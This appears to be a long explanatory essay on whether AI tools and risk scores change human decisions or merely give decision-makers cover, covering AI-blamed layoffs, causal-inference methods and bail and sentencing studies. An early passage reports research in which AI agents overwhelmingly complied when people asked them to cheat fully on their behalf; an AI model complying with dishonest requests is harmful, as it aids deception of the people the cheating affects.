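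The closest experimental evidence comes from Leib and colleagues, who compared human and AI advice and found that both reduced punishment by the same amount. They also cite a 2023 study by Aschauer and others, which found that experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advice to algorithmic advice. So if the loan officer who wanted cover could have commissioned a consultant's memo, the score probably protected her no better than the memo would have.

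Another advantage AI may have over a human adviser is obedience. In the Zurich game, A risked losing control by delegating, since only 40% of the Bs who were given the choice made the unfair one. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports that when people asked an agent to cheat fully on their behalf, machines overwhelmingly complied, while humans were much more likely to refuse, even though refusing cost them money. A consultant can decline to endorse a plan, so an organization that wants a particular answer may find software easier to work with.

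### What hiring managers say

Resume.org, a careers website, surveyed 1,000 US hiring managers in December 2025. Of these, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than citing financial constraints, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. This is the most direct evidence of the motive, but it has several weaknesses.

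The statement combines a practice with a reason for it, so it is unclear how managers would have answered if they stressed AI because it really mattered. Managers can also emphasize AI's role without inventing it. According to *The Great Turnover*, Resume.org's own release, 9% of the managers said AI had fully replaced certain roles, 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires, and another 45% reported little or no effect on staffing. If all these percentages describe the same 1,000 people, anywhere from 4% to 45% might have stressed AI where it had little or no effect.

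"Stakeholders" could mean shareholders, customers or the remaining staff, and hiring managers seldom write what a company tells its shareholders. Answers also vary between polls. Two months later, a Resume.org survey of nearly 1,000 business leaders found that AI was the sole reason for eliminating roles at 21% of companies and the main reason at another 19%, according to TechIntelPro. The respondents and questions differed, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on any single percentage. Still, the December survey makes it plausible that many managers *believe* AI is the more welcome explanation.

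### What happened to share prices

In *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that the research firm Oxford Economics suggests AI layoffs are masking a darker reality. A company that cuts jobs because sales are weak would rather have investors think it is becoming more efficient, but investors don't seem to be responding as it would hope.

Investors used to welcome layoffs that a company presented as strategic restructuring, and sell when the cause was falling sales or rising costs, according to Fortune (2025). Analysts at Goldman Sachs then compared recent layoff announcements with earnings reports and share prices. Most of the recent increase in announcements came from companies that gave "benign" reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation and new technology, yet their shares fell by an average of 2%, and the shares of those that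 cited restructuring fell further.

Goldman's "benign" category covers more than AI, and the companies may already have been weak. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*, a summary of the analysis, notes that companies announcing layoffs had faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs than others in their industries, and slower profit growth. Investors may have been reacting to those finances. Testing whether citing AI helps would require comparing the fall with the one that would have followed if the same company had blamed the same cuts on a shortage of money. A 2% drop would mean that citing AI had helped if the drop would otherwise have been 5%.

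The broadcaster CNBC followed 23 large US companies in the S&P 500 that had tied layoffs to AI. On May 15, 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, according to *Why AI layoffs aren't paying off for stocks*. If each share had been equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more would have been down about one time in three, so the count is weak evidence of a pattern. More strikingly, the losing companies had fallen by around 25% on average, according to the business newsletter Briefs, in a market that had been reaching record highs. Salesforce was down about 32% since it announced 4,000 cuts in September 2025, and Nike about 35% since January.

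But those prices reflect months of other news. The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)* describes a sell-off in software companies that investors feared AI would disrupt. That could have hurt Salesforce regardless of what it said about its staff. The 25% average also leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen. Some announcements do raise share prices, at least at first. Shares in the payments company Block surged after it said it would cut nearly half its workforce and use AI to automate more work.

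### Why executives might cite AI anyway

Executives may overestimate how much investors reward them for citing AI. J.P. Gownder, an analyst at Forrester, told The Daily Upside that chief executives love AI washing because "it makes them sound innovative". An executive can want to sound innovative without checking whether investors reward it. Participants in the experiment by Feier and colleagues instead underestimated the benefit of using an algorithm. Delegating to the algorithm was safer for them than delegating to a person if the result was a failure, but they were not significantly more likely to do it.

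The reward may also have been real and then faded. If talk of restructuring used to lift share prices, executives who learned the job in those years could still be talking that way out of habit. They also get less feedback than the students in Zurich, who improved with practice because they played ten rounds and saw the result of each. A chief executive announces few mass layoffs and never sees how the shares would have moved after a different explanation.

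Consumers and employees, as well as investors, hear the reason a company gives for layoffs. Knowledge at Wharton describes research in which consumers reacted far more negatively to layoffs when the company was moving the jobs abroad, so the stated reason can affect a company's image. Employees may see AI as a worse reason than most. Quartz cites a survey by the consultancy Mercer that found the share of employees worried about losing their jobs to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40%. Quartz contrasts companies that blame AI with the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which cut 1,700 jobs in January while posting strong results and said it was removing layers of the organization.

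Finally, executives may sincerely expect AI to do the work, which would give them a reason to cite it even if their shares fall. According to a second Fortune report (2025), Goldman Sachs found that companies that had discussed AI in connection with their workforce cut job openings more sharply in 2025 than others did. This finding fits sincere belief, since a company that was only telling investors a story would have had no need to hire less. It doesn't prove sincerity, however, because a company short of money would also hire less.

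## How can one test whether AI changed a decision?

Asking decision-makers whether AI changed their minds provides little evidence, because even sincere people can be wrong about their own reasons. Researchers instead try to estimate what the same people would have decided without the AI system. They have mostly studied statistical risk scores and image-recognition software, but the same logic applies to a language model that drafts recommendations.

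### Why agreement proves little

The easiest figure to collect is how often staff agree with a tool, but it reveals almost nothing about whether they defer to it unless we also know how often they agree without seeing its recommendation. Suppose loan officers agree with a tool's recommendation in 95% of cases. If officers who can't see the recommendation still agree with it 93% of the time, showing it to them adds only two percentage points.

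People and tools often agree because they read the same files and many cases are easy. Agreement is also high when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI tool that flagged 11% of them as present. Radiologists who made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the flags ended up agreeing with the AI on 89% of findings. Someone who marked every finding absent without looking at the X-rays would have agreed with the AI just as often.

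*Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu et al., 2025) defines reliance as the rate at which people replace their initial judgments with the AI's recommendations. Agreement is broader because it also includes cases where the initial judgment already matched the AI's.

Override rates are also ambiguous. A low rate could mean that officers defer to the tool or that they would have made the same decisions without it. A tool can also influence decisions even when the override rate is high. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who frequently overrode an algorithm. Release rates still fell sharply at the score where its recommendation switched from release to detain.

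### Quoting the tool only when it agrees

Letters and reports can mislead even more than agreement rates if staff practise *selective citation*, quoting the tool only when its output matches their own view.

Suppose the lending agency's officers decide 1,000 applications without regard for the tool, and refuse 600. The tool recommends refusal for 450 of those 600, and for 150 of the 400 applicants whom the officers approve. The officers quote the tool in the 450 refusal letters where it supports them. They mention irregular income in the other 150, and the approval letters give no reasons. Someone who reads all the letters will find 450 citations of the tool and no disagreements. The full log would show that the officers and the tool disagreed in 300 cases, and that the tool changed no decisions.

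To detect selective citation, an auditor needs the tool's output for every case, including those whose letters don't mention the tool. The auditor can then compare how often staff cite the tool when it agrees with them and when it doesn't. A large gap is good evidence of selective citation, but it doesn't prove that the tool had no effect, since staff may have followed it in some of the cases where they cite it.

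There is little direct evidence on how common the practice is. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that in a child-protection trial in Colorado, teams of social workers wrote down a family's risk score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. The rate was about the same for low and high scores, so the teams were not just noting the alarming ones. But these were routine internal notes, and staff who have to justify a refusal to an angry applicant have more reason to be selective.

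### Hiding the output in randomly chosen cases

The most direct test is to hide the tool's output in randomly chosen cases, so that the cases with and without visible output are alike on average. If decisions in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, seeing the output caused the difference.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets a defendant go without paying a deposit. A risk assessment based on age and criminal history recommended one or the other. The researchers had the recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in some. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation 69.9% of the time when it was hidden and 75.5% of the time when it was shown. The overall rate of cash bail was almost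 the same, at 25.2% when the recommendation was hidden and 25.6% when it was shown.

The overall rate changed little because two larger changes in opposite directions partly offset each other, so comparing only the overall rates would suggest that the tool had no effect. According to the published counts, when the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases if the recommendation was hidden and 52% if it was visible. When the tool recommended a signature bond, showing the recommendation reduced cash bail from 15% to 11%, though this smaller change could be due to chance.

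The Colorado trial followed 4,681 children whose families had been reported to the authorities. Giving social workers a risk score changed which children they investigated, but not the total number of investigations. They focused more on children who suffered harm and less on children in better health. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by an estimated 21%, though this result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Grimon and Mills found clearer evidence that a broader index of harm fell.

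Randomly hiding a tool's output in some cases can still give the wrong answer about its effect in normal use. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that someone who sees the output in only half of her cases may treat it differently than if she always saw it. She may ignore it to handle all her cases consistently. She may also respond less after a run of high-risk warnings, or stop trusting the tool after seeing it make mistakes. In Dane County, the one judge who took part saw the assessment only for even-numbered cases.

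An officer might also learn from the visible scores and apply what they learned to cases where the score is hidden, which would make the tool's effect look too small. Researchers can reduce both problems by giving the tool to only some officers or offices.

A trial also measures only the effect of what it removes. The director described earlier began refusing more applicants because software could write the required assessment in seconds. If an experimenter hides the score but the software still writes the assessments, the trial will miss that effect. To detect it, the experimenter would have to remove the whole system from some offices. Testing whether AI in particular mattered, rather than having anything at all to cite, would require a third group of officers who receive a consultant's memo instead.

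### Recording the decision before the output appears

An agency can require officers to enter a provisional decision before the software reveals its score. Unlike a randomized trial, this gives evidence about individual cases. If an officer enters "approve", sees a score of 82, and then enters "refuse", the score very probably changed the decision.

In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, eight of the radiologists made their own assessments before seeing the AI's flags. Together they assessed 10,560 findings and changed their minds about only 70 after seeing the flags. Nearly all of their 89% agreement with the AI therefore existed before they saw its output.

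But committing to an answer makes people less willing to change it. The other eleven radiologists, who saw the flags from the start, marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% among those who had committed first. The method therefore probably understates AI's influence in offices where staff see the output immediately.

The log can also miss decisions that depend on having a score to cite. The officer who dared to refuse only once she had one could truthfully enter "refuse" as her provisional view, and the log would show no change. It would record her opinion of the applicant, but the test requires knowing what she would have signed without the score. Staff who expect an audit can also enter whatever they think the tool will recommend.

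### Rerunning a case with a different output

Another approach is to change the AI's output while keeping the case the same. If software makes the decision alone, an investigator can often do this exactly by changing the score and rerunning the program. But people remember cases they have already decided, so researchers have to vary the output across many cases or show different versions to different people. Giving officials false scores for real applicants would be unfair to the applicants.

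Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that predicted admission and rated each applicant from 1 to 10. The models gave different ratings to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's rating the admissions officers would see.

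When the models disagreed, showing the officers the higher rating instead of the lower one raised the admission rate by only 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Admission rates did rise steadily with the displayed rating, but probably because the officers saw the same strengths in the files as the models did, rather than because the rating swayed them.

The result doesn't rule out a modest effect. The margin of error extends to an increase of about 1.1 percentage points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower rating, so the higher rating could have improved their chances by about a quarter. The officers also saw a rating for every applicant, so the study tests whether the rating's value mattered and can't show what they would have decided without one.

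Sometimes an accident, rather than an experimenter, changes a tool's output. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault caused workers on a child-welfare hotline to see some incorrect risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The workers could also draw on what the caller had said and on the family's records. But the fault did not affect families at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed in other ways. Albright, however, cites a study of sentencing guidelines, a simpler kind of tool, in which mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence changed the sentences judges gave.

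### Score thresholds and changes of tool

If the agency's rule is "decline above 75", applicants who score 75 and 76 are nearly identical, but officers receive opposite advice about them. A jump in refusals between the two scores suggests that the advice changed decisions. The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the prediction, which is almost the same on both sides of the cutoff, or about applicants far from it.

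It can mislead if something else also changes at 75, such as a rule that supervisors review every file above that score. Albright faced this problem in Kentucky and isolated the effect of the recommendations by using data from before they were introduced. The standard method also assumes that crossing the cutoff determines how the person is treated. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that risk scores often only inform a human decision, so a score of 40 or 90 can sway an officer without producing any jump at 75.

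Such jumps can be hard to interpret, as the X-ray study shows. The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. At that threshold, the share of radiologists marking a finding as present jumped by 24 percentage points among those who saw the flags from the start, and by 11 points among those who committed to a judgment before seeing them. Yet after seeing the AI's output, the second group added only 47 of the findings the AI had flagged for them, or about 4%. Unless those changes were concentrated near the threshold, part of the 11-point jump must have had another cause.

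One test is to compare decisions made before and after an organization introduces, changes or removes a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the hotline workers' decisions changed markedly after Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016. Because the whole system arrives at once, this comparison can detect effects of cost, and of the cover a tool gives decision-makers, that other tests miss.

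A before-and-after comparison will also pick up the effects of a new manager, a smaller budget or a recent scandal. Even if nothing else happens, the tool may change in several ways at once, as it did at Immigration and Customs Enforcement. A comparison group that kept the old arrangements helps, but many studies remain weak. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies of risk assessment in criminal justice. It found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of the studies were judged to be at serious risk of bias.

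### Documents that show which came first

Emails, drafts and software logs are dated. If an officer drafted a refusal letter on Monday and the AI score arrived on Wednesday, the score can't have prompted the draft.

An officer who drafted a refusal before seeing the AI score might still have discarded it if the score had been low. A step she could not easily reverse, such as telling the applicant, would be better evidence that her decision was final. Cases where the score didn't support the planned decision are also useful. If officers went ahead with planned refusals whenever the score was low, they probably didn't need a high score to refuse in the other cases.

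Document dates are less informative about whether AI made a decision easier to defend or carry out. A director who has wanted more refusals for years will leave plenty of documents that predate the tool. They show what the director wanted, but the director might not have acted on it without the tool. A lack of earlier documents proves little, because people often settle things in conversation.

### A worked example with 620 letters

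Suppose the agency receives 1,000 applications, and imagine being able to see what would happen to each one both with and without the tool.

| Without the tool | With the tool | Applications |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Refused | 560 |
| Approved | Refused | 60 |
| Refused | Approved | 40 |
| Approved | Approved | 340 |

The agency would refuse 600 applicants without the tool and refuses 620 with it. All 620 refusal letters cite the tool. The tool caused 60 of those refusals, or 9.7%, and the other 560 are AI-justified. It also caused 40 approvals, so it changed 100 decisions in total, five times the net increase of 20 refusals.

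In practice nobody can see this table, because each application goes through the agency only once, either with the tool or without it. A randomized experiment that records only the decisions would show just the two refusal rates, 60% without the tool and 62% with it. The agency would need roughly 9,300 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

### How much can two refusal rates reveal?

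*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows what one can infer about individual cases from such rates. Its *probability of necessity* is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a given cause, given that both occurred. Here it is the probability that a refusal citing the tool would have been an approval without the tool. In the example, the true value is 9.7%, but the experimenter doesn't know that.

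Let *a* be the refusal rate with the tool and *b* the rate without it. If the tool did not lower the refusal rate, the probability of necessity lies between these limits:

- **Minimum:** (*a* − *b*) / *a* = (0.62 − 0.60) / 0.62 = 3.2%
- **Maximum:** the smaller of *a* and 1 − *b*, divided by *a* = 0.40 / 0.62 = 64.5%

At the minimum, the tool turned 20 approvals into refusals and changed nothing else. At the maximum, it caused 400 of the 620 refusals, because the agency would have approved only 400 applicants without it. In that case it must also have turned 380 refusals into approvals, or there would have been more than 620 refusals. Both cases produce the same two refusal rates.

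These limits assume that the applicants handled with the tool were similar to those handled without it, which random assignment ensures on average. They also assume that using the tool on one applicant does not affect the decision on another. Finally, they treat 60% and 62% as exact, though a real experiment would have a margin of error.

Analysts often want a single number, and they can get one by assuming that the tool never prevents a refusal. The probability of necessity then equals the minimum, 3.2%. The assumption is false in this example, because the tool prevented 40 refusals. An analyst who relied on it would attribute 20 refusals to the tool, when the tool caused 60.

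More detailed records can narrow the range without that assumption. *Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (Kuroki, 2012) shows how to use the characteristics of individual cases, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of how the causes are connected. The tool's recommendation is especially useful to record.

Suppose the tool recommended refusal for exactly the 620 applicants whom the agency refused, and the experimenter also knows what the tool recommended in cases where officers couldn't see the recommendation. Among applicants the tool recommended refusing, officers refuse 100% when they see the recommendation and 90.3% when they don't. The minimum and maximum are then both 9.7%, the correct answer.

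The range narrows to a single value only because these officers always follow the tool's recommendations. In Dane County, where the judge often did not follow them, the same step raises the minimum from under 2% of all cash bail decisions to about 16% of those the tool had recommended, while the maximum stays at 100%.

Combining an experiment with records of ordinary use can help too. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a drug. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The trial alone implies a probability of necessity of at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of the patients choose the drug, and 2 per 1,000 of those users die. Among all patients, 15 per 1,000 die, one more than if nobody took the drug. Users' deaths also amount to one per 1,000 of all patients, so the drug must have caused every one of them. Tian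 and Pearl chose the numbers to make the point, but an agency whose officers choose whether to open a score could combine its data in the same way.

### Why the rates seldom settle one applicant's case

Courts have often treated a doubling of risk as enough to hold someone responsible, according to Tian and Pearl. If a cause at least doubles the rate of an outcome, the minimum probability of necessity is 50% or more. But a refusal rate that starts at 60% cannot double, and even if the tool led the agency to refuse everyone, the minimum would be only 40%. Where refusals are this common, comparing overall rates can never show that the tool probably caused a given refusal.

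Even the true figure of 9.7% is an average over 620 people. The agency would almost certainly have refused an applicant with three recent defaults anyway, while someone with a sound record and one odd payslip might well have been refused because of the score. To find out whether the score changed her outcome, an applicant needs evidence from her own file, such as a provisional decision that the officer later changed.

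### Decisions that happen only once

Suppose a manufacturer cuts 400 jobs and announces that AI has made them unnecessary. The restructuring happens only once, so an investigator can't run a randomized test or compare refusal rates, and would have to rely on timing, budgets and drafts.

Timing is most useful for testing whether AI determined the number of job cuts. If the finance department set a target of 400 cuts in March and the company first assessed what AI could do in June, the assessment did not produce the target. Budgets can show whether the company acted as though software would take over the work. If it did, one would expect spending on software and training, and cuts concentrated in the jobs the software can do. Cutting the same share of every department looks more like an effort to save money. Earlier drafts of the announcement may give another reason, such as falling orders,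 and the communications staff may have added AI later.

Each of these clues has an innocent explanation. A company that sets a savings target before looking for technology to meet it might have abandoned the cuts if it had found none. Managers may cut jobs before buying software because they sincerely expect it to be ready soon. AI may also have affected only part of the decision. The manufacturer might have needed to cut 400 jobs whatever happened, but chosen which 400 based on what AI could do.

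The most useful document may be a plan for what to do if the software fails. If a trial went badly and the company still cut all 400 jobs on schedule, AI was probably not necessary to the decision. If the company postponed the cuts until the software worked, AI was probably necessary, even if managers had already wanted to save the money.

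## Do judges follow risk scores, ignore them or use them as cover?

Courts are among the best places to see how risk scores affect decisions, because a court sets bail thousands of times, often with the same tool and the same few judges. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides on what terms the defendant may leave jail before trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, or require a deposit, which poorer defendants may be unable to pay. Many courts also give the judge a risk score, which estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. Most of these tools are simple checklists that predate language models. Kentucky has used some kind of algorithm in these decisions since the 1970s, according to the economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018).

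### Kentucky before and after June 2011

Albright's study of Kentucky separates a tool's advice from its prediction, which few other studies do. A court officer interviewed each defendant and answered 12 yes-or-no questions. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior misdemeanor conviction added 2. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge, described the arrest and could mention the risk level. The judge set bail within a few minutes.

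The June 2011 law required officers to mention the risk level and added a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants got no recommendation either way. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, month by month. If something else, such as crowded jails, had made Kentucky's judges more lenient that summer, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, but they did not. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, the share who got bail without a money requirement rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%. Albright excluded offenses for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because that would have changed the mix of defendants judges saw.

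Her other comparison uses the cutoff between 13 and 14 points, above which the recommendation no longer applied. The label also changed there from "moderate" to "high", both before and after the law, so Albright estimated the jump in lenient decisions at the cutoff in each period. She did the same at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation didn't.

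| Cutoff | Jump in lenient decisions before the law | Jump after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

The jump in leniency between moderate and high risk grew by 6.2 percentage points, about 40% of the 16% base rate for defendants who scored 14. Some of the growth could have come from judges who never heard the risk level until the law made officers mention it. At the low-moderate cutoff, the jump before the law was already 80% of its later size, so Albright infers that judges were using the levels in about 80% of cases. New attention to the labels in the remaining 20% could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. This leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, the 30–40% increase she reports.

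The range is less certain than it looks because the calculation treats the earlier jumps as exact. They are rough estimates, since the data from before the law cover less than three months. But a simpler check supports the same conclusion. Albright looked at people who faced only misdemeanor charges and had no risk factors. Any judge could tell that they were low risk, so the label added very little information. Lenient decisions for this group also rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 66%.

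About 46 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants got lenient bail after the law, and about 31 of those 46 would have got it anyway. A judge could have cited the recommendation in all 46 cases, but the law changed the decision in only about 15.

### Did judges want cover?

Albright tests two theories of why the recommendation worked. The first is that recommendations only convey information. If so, the new ones should have changed nothing, because judges could already learn the risk level. The second is that the legislature's advice let judges share the blame for a release that went wrong. In her model, judges don't need this protection for harsh decisions, because a defendant in jail has no chance to commit a new crime and the judge seldom looks wrong. The second theory therefore predicts more leniency for low- and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones, which is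 what Albright found.

The result counts against the information theory, but it doesn't show that judges were avoiding blame, because any other motive for following a recommendation, apart from the information it carries, would produce the same pattern. Stevenson and Doleac describe the Kentucky statute as making release without a money bond the "presumptive default" for these defendants, so judges may have done what they thought the law asked of them. Judges who went along also didn't have to give a reason. An abstract of the study on the Minneapolis Fed's website describes the mechanism more broadly, as recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could be blame, effort or the discomfort of defying the legislature.

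Saving effort seems the weakest of these explanations on its own, because the effort saved was only a few words on the phone. But it is hard to separate from avoiding blame, since a judge who gives a reason may later have to defend it.

The Intercept (2020), citing a study by Megan Stevenson, reports that releases without bail in Kentucky rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but that more than half of the gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. If judges had got used to accepting the default, the effect should have lasted or grown. The decline is also hard to explain if judges used the recommendation as cover, because they could have pointed to it as easily in 2016 as in 2011. It fits better with judges obeying an instruction while it was new. But Kentucky also replaced its checklist with a different tool in July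 2013, so other things may have contributed.

Elections provide a better test of whether blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Shortly before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Public scrutiny can explain this timing. The information in a recommendation and the effort of overriding it can't, because neither changes as an election approaches.

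This is good evidence that judges respond to the threat of blame, but weaker evidence that they use the tool to escape it. Stevenson and Doleac note that judges tend to pass harsher sentences as reelection approaches, with or without a risk score. They also note the common belief that voters punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but may not notice when a judge detains someone unnecessarily. An elected judge could therefore detain more high-risk defendants before an election without considering the tool. If the same judges became no harsher toward people the tool recommended releasing, that would suggest the recommendation mattered.

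The tool may also expose officials to more blame when they defy it. Albright mentions a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail didn't match the man's risk assessment. As an example of the opposite effect, she cites reporting that New York judges routinely told their courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. These are anecdotes, but they show officials and their critics using an outside rule to assign blame.

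In an earlier study by Angelova and colleagues, the less accurate judges detained more low-risk defendants after handling a case in which another defendant had been charged with a serious violent crime while free awaiting trial. The researchers treat this as an overreaction to a vivid event, though Albright suggests it could also reflect a fear of visible mistakes. Either way, the finding describes how judges act under pressure and doesn't show whether a recommendation relieves that pressure.

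Fear of blame very probably affects bail decisions, and it plausibly explains some of the change in Kentucky, but nobody has measured how much. This leaves open how far judges were using the tool to deflect blame, though it doesn't affect whether AI caused the extra lenient decisions.

### Most advice still goes unheeded

Even after the law took effect, Kentucky judges required money bail from roughly half of the defendants for whom it recommended lenient bail. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Stevenson and Doleac calculate that full compliance would have raised the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial by 37 percentage points. The share actually rose 4 points, from 63% to 67%, and fell below its starting level within a couple of years.

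The 4-point rise is compatible with Albright's 15 because the two figures measure different things. Albright counted the bail terms that judges set, while Stevenson and Doleac counted the people who left jail. Many defendants can pay the deposit, and for them a lenient decision saves money without changing whether they go home. The recommendation could therefore change judges' decisions substantially but have little effect on the jail population, which the legislature had introduced it to reduce.

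Virginia's risk tool seems at first to have influenced judges even less. The state adopted it in 2002 for sentencing people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses. It was meant to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders so that judges could divert them to probation, community sanctions or, for those facing prison, a shorter stay in jail. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the share of eligible offenders diverted went from 34% to 33%, and the share incarcerated from 81% to 82%. The median judge diverted only about 40% of the people the tool recommended. Diversion rates for low-risk offenders ranged from around 20% among the strictest judges to almost 70% among the most lenient.

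Those flat totals, including Virginia's nearly unchanged incarceration rate, hide changes in individual sentences, as the overall bail rate did in Dane County. Stevenson and Doleac's later paper, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), found that the state's judges changed their sentences in response to the tool but departed from its advice in systematic ways. An earlier version found that the tool led to longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

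Judges do not depart from recommendations at random, so a recommendation that applies equally to everyone can change decisions for one group more than another. These departures can help or harm. Pruss (2023) notes in *Ghosting the Machine* that Virginia's tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it. But in Kentucky, judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities in release grew.

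Judges also differ widely in how often they follow risk assessments. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, report that 15% of judges follow release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% follow them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, area and previous occupation help to predict the rate, but half of the variation could not be explained by anything the researchers observed. *Judging Risk* finds that Virginia judges also vary widely in their use of risk assessment and are divided in their attitudes to it.

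Judges sometimes override a risk score because they know something it leaves out, but an override is not good evidence of a better decision. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 10% of judges predicted misconduct better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 90% did worse, and nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

### Two randomized trials of the same tool

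The Dane County trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). In its interim results, the judge agreed with the tool somewhat more often when it was visible. The PSA adds up points for age and eight facts about criminal history, and a local formula turns the scores into a recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation, and by law also had to weigh matters such as the defendant's ties to the community.

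The final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) show that decisions moved modestly toward the tool's advice. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new crime, 45% got a signature bond (which requires no deposit) when the court could see the assessment, compared with 58% when it could not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

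Changes of this size probably come from borderline cases. PBS Wisconsin described one from May 2018, involving a man with several misdemeanor charges and one missed court date. The Dane County court commissioner, the official who presides at these hearings, thought it a "close call" and followed the tool's recommendation of a signature bond, a signed promise in place of cash bail. The man appeared in court two months later but broke his promise that October. In a case like this, a recommendation can tip the decision, and the official might later be glad to have it as a justification.

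None of this improved the results the county cared about. The rate of new criminal activity was 28% with the assessment and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Griffin and colleagues' best guess is that the tool sorted people poorly by risk and that bail deterred very few of them. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. The tool caused some decisions but did not serve its purpose, like the worthless loan score that officers still obey.

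A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, found a larger effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 9,855 first arrests. Judges decided from an online file, without a hearing, and researchers randomly chose which defendants' files included the assessment. Based on the published counts, when the tool recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it in about 20% of cases if they couldn't see the assessment and 28% if they could. When the tool did not recommend it, the rates were about 15% and 16%.

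An 8-point difference in a sample this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Tian and Pearl's lower limit implies that at least 28% of the releases that followed a visible recommendation would not have happened without the tool. The rest might have happened anyway. The tool had a substantial effect even though judges who saw a recommendation to release refused it 72% of the time.

The two trials fit the idea of cover only loosely. Utah judges responded to advice to be lenient, when an excuse is most useful. In Dane County the clearest response was to advice to be strict, when a judge has less need of an excuse. Judges there may have feared defying a warning, but the score may equally have persuaded them. In both trials judges saw the score and the recommendation together, so the results can't separate the effect of the advice from that of the information, which Albright was able to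 do.

The Utah results appeared in 2026, but they concern an old-fashioned points system. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a newer kind of AI by giving the Dane County cases to a language model. Deciding alone, the model was worse than the judge at predicting who would miss court or offend after release without bail. That was in 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since. No judge saw the model's answers, so the test also doesn't show whether judges would follow such a model.

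### Sidestepping the official tool

Trials like these record what a court decided, but interviews and observation can show how its staff used the tool. Albright cites work by Angèle Christin and by Dasha Pruss as evidence of a gap between the expected and actual use of algorithms. Christin did an ethnography of judges and prosecutors who had a pretrial risk tool. According to Pruss, they worried that the technology could be used to monitor their performance and narrow their discretion, and they resisted it. If a tool records every time a judge disagrees with it, the judge's superiors can question those decisions, so a record that gives cover to judges who comply can also threaten those who don't.

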